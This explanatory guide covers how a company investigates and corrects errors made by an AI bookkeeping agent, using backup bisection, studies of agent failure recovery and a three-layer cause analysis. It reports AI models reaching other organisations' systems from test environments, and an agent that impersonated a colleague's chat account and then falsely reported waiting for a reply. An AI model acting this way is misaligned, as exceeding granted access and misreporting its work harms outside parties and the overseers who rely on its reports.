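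5. Correct the records without erasing history. Bookkeepers add a new entry that reverses the wrong one, then a third with the right customer, each dated on the day of the correction. If they overwrote the original, nobody could explain the statements that customers had already received.
6. Notify everyone who relied on the wrong records, such as the customers, the auditor and, where the law requires it, a regulator. A first notice doesn't have to wait for a full explanation. If the Philadelphia tip had reached investigators, they could have spent nine days on it after Anthropic knew it was false.

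When the agent goes back to work, reviewers should return to full checking, as after any other change.

A wider search can still miss incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent for the search to save time, and that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. It was about seven months old, so a company that deleted its logs after six months might never have found it.

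Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding them again is some evidence that the method works, but there are only four, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. Wrenfield should likewise look for what the known errors share, which may be a supplier or a setting rather than the type of task.

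### Finding the first bad run by halving

To work out which items a fault may have affected, staff need to know when it began. Suppose a restore fails at Wrenfield, and the company has 90 nightly backups, the newest of which is known to be bad. If the fault persisted once it began, every backup after the first bad one is also bad. Staff can then find the first bad one by restoring the middle backup, ruling out the half that can't contain it, and repeating the process on the other half.

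| Check | Night restored | Result | Nights on which the fault may have begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Good | 46 to 90 |
| 2 | 68 | Bad | 46 to 68 |
| 3 | 57 | Good | 58 to 68 |
| 4 | 63 | Bad | 58 to 63 |
| 5 | 60 | Good | 61 to 63 |
| 6 | 62 | Bad | 61 or 62 |
| 7 | 61 | Bad | 61 |

This method can find the first bad night among up to 2ᵏ nights with *k* checks. Six checks cover 64 nights and seven cover 128, so 90 nights need at most seven. Staff can then look at what changed just before night 61. To confirm the cause, they can run the backup job on the same data with the old setting and with the new one.

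The method is unreliable if the fault comes and goes. Suppose it began on night 20 but spoils only one backup in three. If the backup from night 45 happens to be good, staff will discard the first 45 nights and settle on a date at least 26 days too late. They will see no sign of the mistake, because the search always ends with a single night. They could restore several neighbouring backups at each point, but they would need eight for a 95% chance of including a bad one. That could take more than 50 restores, compared with 90 to check every backup.

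Halving can also give the wrong date if someone repaired the fault and it later returned, or if there were two faults. If the company had kept only 30 backups and all were bad, staff would learn only that the fault was at least 30 days old.

The method needs adapting for matches, because most matches are correct even on a bad night. At 50 errors a month, fewer than two occur per night on average. Staff would do better to compare whole weeks, checking all the payments from customers with similar names. In a bad week, about 12 of these roughly 47 payments would be matched wrongly.

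### Why restoring the agent is often not enough

Once staff know the last good night, they may want to restore the agent's state from that night. Wang and colleagues examined how often this would work in 95 failed runs from six systems, in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote programs. For each run, they recorded where the error began and whether restoring the agent's own state, such as its plan and notes, to just before that point would have been enough.

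Restoring the agent would have been enough to repair the error in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in something a restored agent would follow again, such as its plan, instructions or stopping rule. In the other four, the error had spread to information that several agents shared.

It is also difficult to know how far back to go. For 88 of the runs, people had marked the step they considered the decisive mistake. Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the error at the same step in 40 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. When the origin was earlier, the plan or a list of facts usually contained the wrong assumption, and the agent acted on it at the marked step. Restoring the agent to just before that step would have left the assumption in place.

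The agents' own attempts to recover had the same weakness. In 34 runs they responded to trouble, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the error. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. In 68 runs, the trace contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven.

The figures are rough. Claude read the traces and filled in the records, and no person has checked a sample of them. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun any agent, so whether a restore would have been enough is a judgement about each trace. In 92 of the runs, the agents did nothing that affected a shared or outside system. Wrenfield's matching agent changes the ledger every night, so a restore could probably repair a smaller share of its errors than 35 in 95.

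Wang and colleagues describe an agent, from a different collection, that did change a shared system. It worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name.

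A restored agent may also repeat actions that already took effect, including payments. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request an identifier and refusing duplicates, but an agent writes a new request each time and may word it differently. Before restarting an agent, Wrenfield should list what the agent has already done outside its memory. The payment system should take the identifier from the invoice, not from the agent's request, so that it can detect duplicates.

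### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Correcting the entries doesn't stop the error from happening again. For each incident, Wu looks for three layers of cause: the trigger that set it off, the amplifier that spread it and the concealer that kept people from noticing. Investigators also have to explain why the failure didn't happen earlier, which often means finding several conditions, each harmless alone, that had never occurred together.

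| Layer | Examples from Wu's system | Possible cause at Wrenfield |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A malformed character in some scraped text | A new customer joins whose name resembles an existing one |
| Amplifier | A script that mixed error messages with its results | The instructions let the agent match payments by name alone |
| Concealer | A status file that wrongly recorded success | The daily report counts completed matches but not guesses |

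If Wrenfield only tells its agent how to distinguish these two customers, the agent will make the same mistake with the next similar pair. Wu argues that there will always be new triggers, but a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers, and its owner can change them. Requiring the agent to match on an invoice number as well as a name would protect every pair of customers. If the agent reported how many payments it matched by name alone, Wrenfield could notice a new problem sooner.

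According to Wu, every failure that recurred on the system came back after a repair that fixed only the trigger. In one case, a script used a standard piece of code without loading it. Wu and Claude fixed that script, but two days later an automatic tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. A safety feature then skipped the faulty section in all eight, so every test passed.

Wu now aims to follow each repair with a written rule, and then with a program that searches all the code for violations. No failure covered by such a program had recurred by the end of the study. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the study lasted only weeks and some of the programs were added partway through. The claim about triggers may also reflect hindsight bias, because it is easy to conclude that a repair was too narrow once the failure has recurred, and Wu and Claude were judging their own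 repairs.

Repairs can also cause new hidden failures. A program that Wu added to retry failed operations returned error codes that silently stopped 20 scripts partway through. During the backup investigation, Wu and Claude also corrected a real fault in file ownership that was unrelated to the problem, which they realised only because the backups kept failing. Wrenfield should therefore keep an incident open until new work passes the check that exposed the error.
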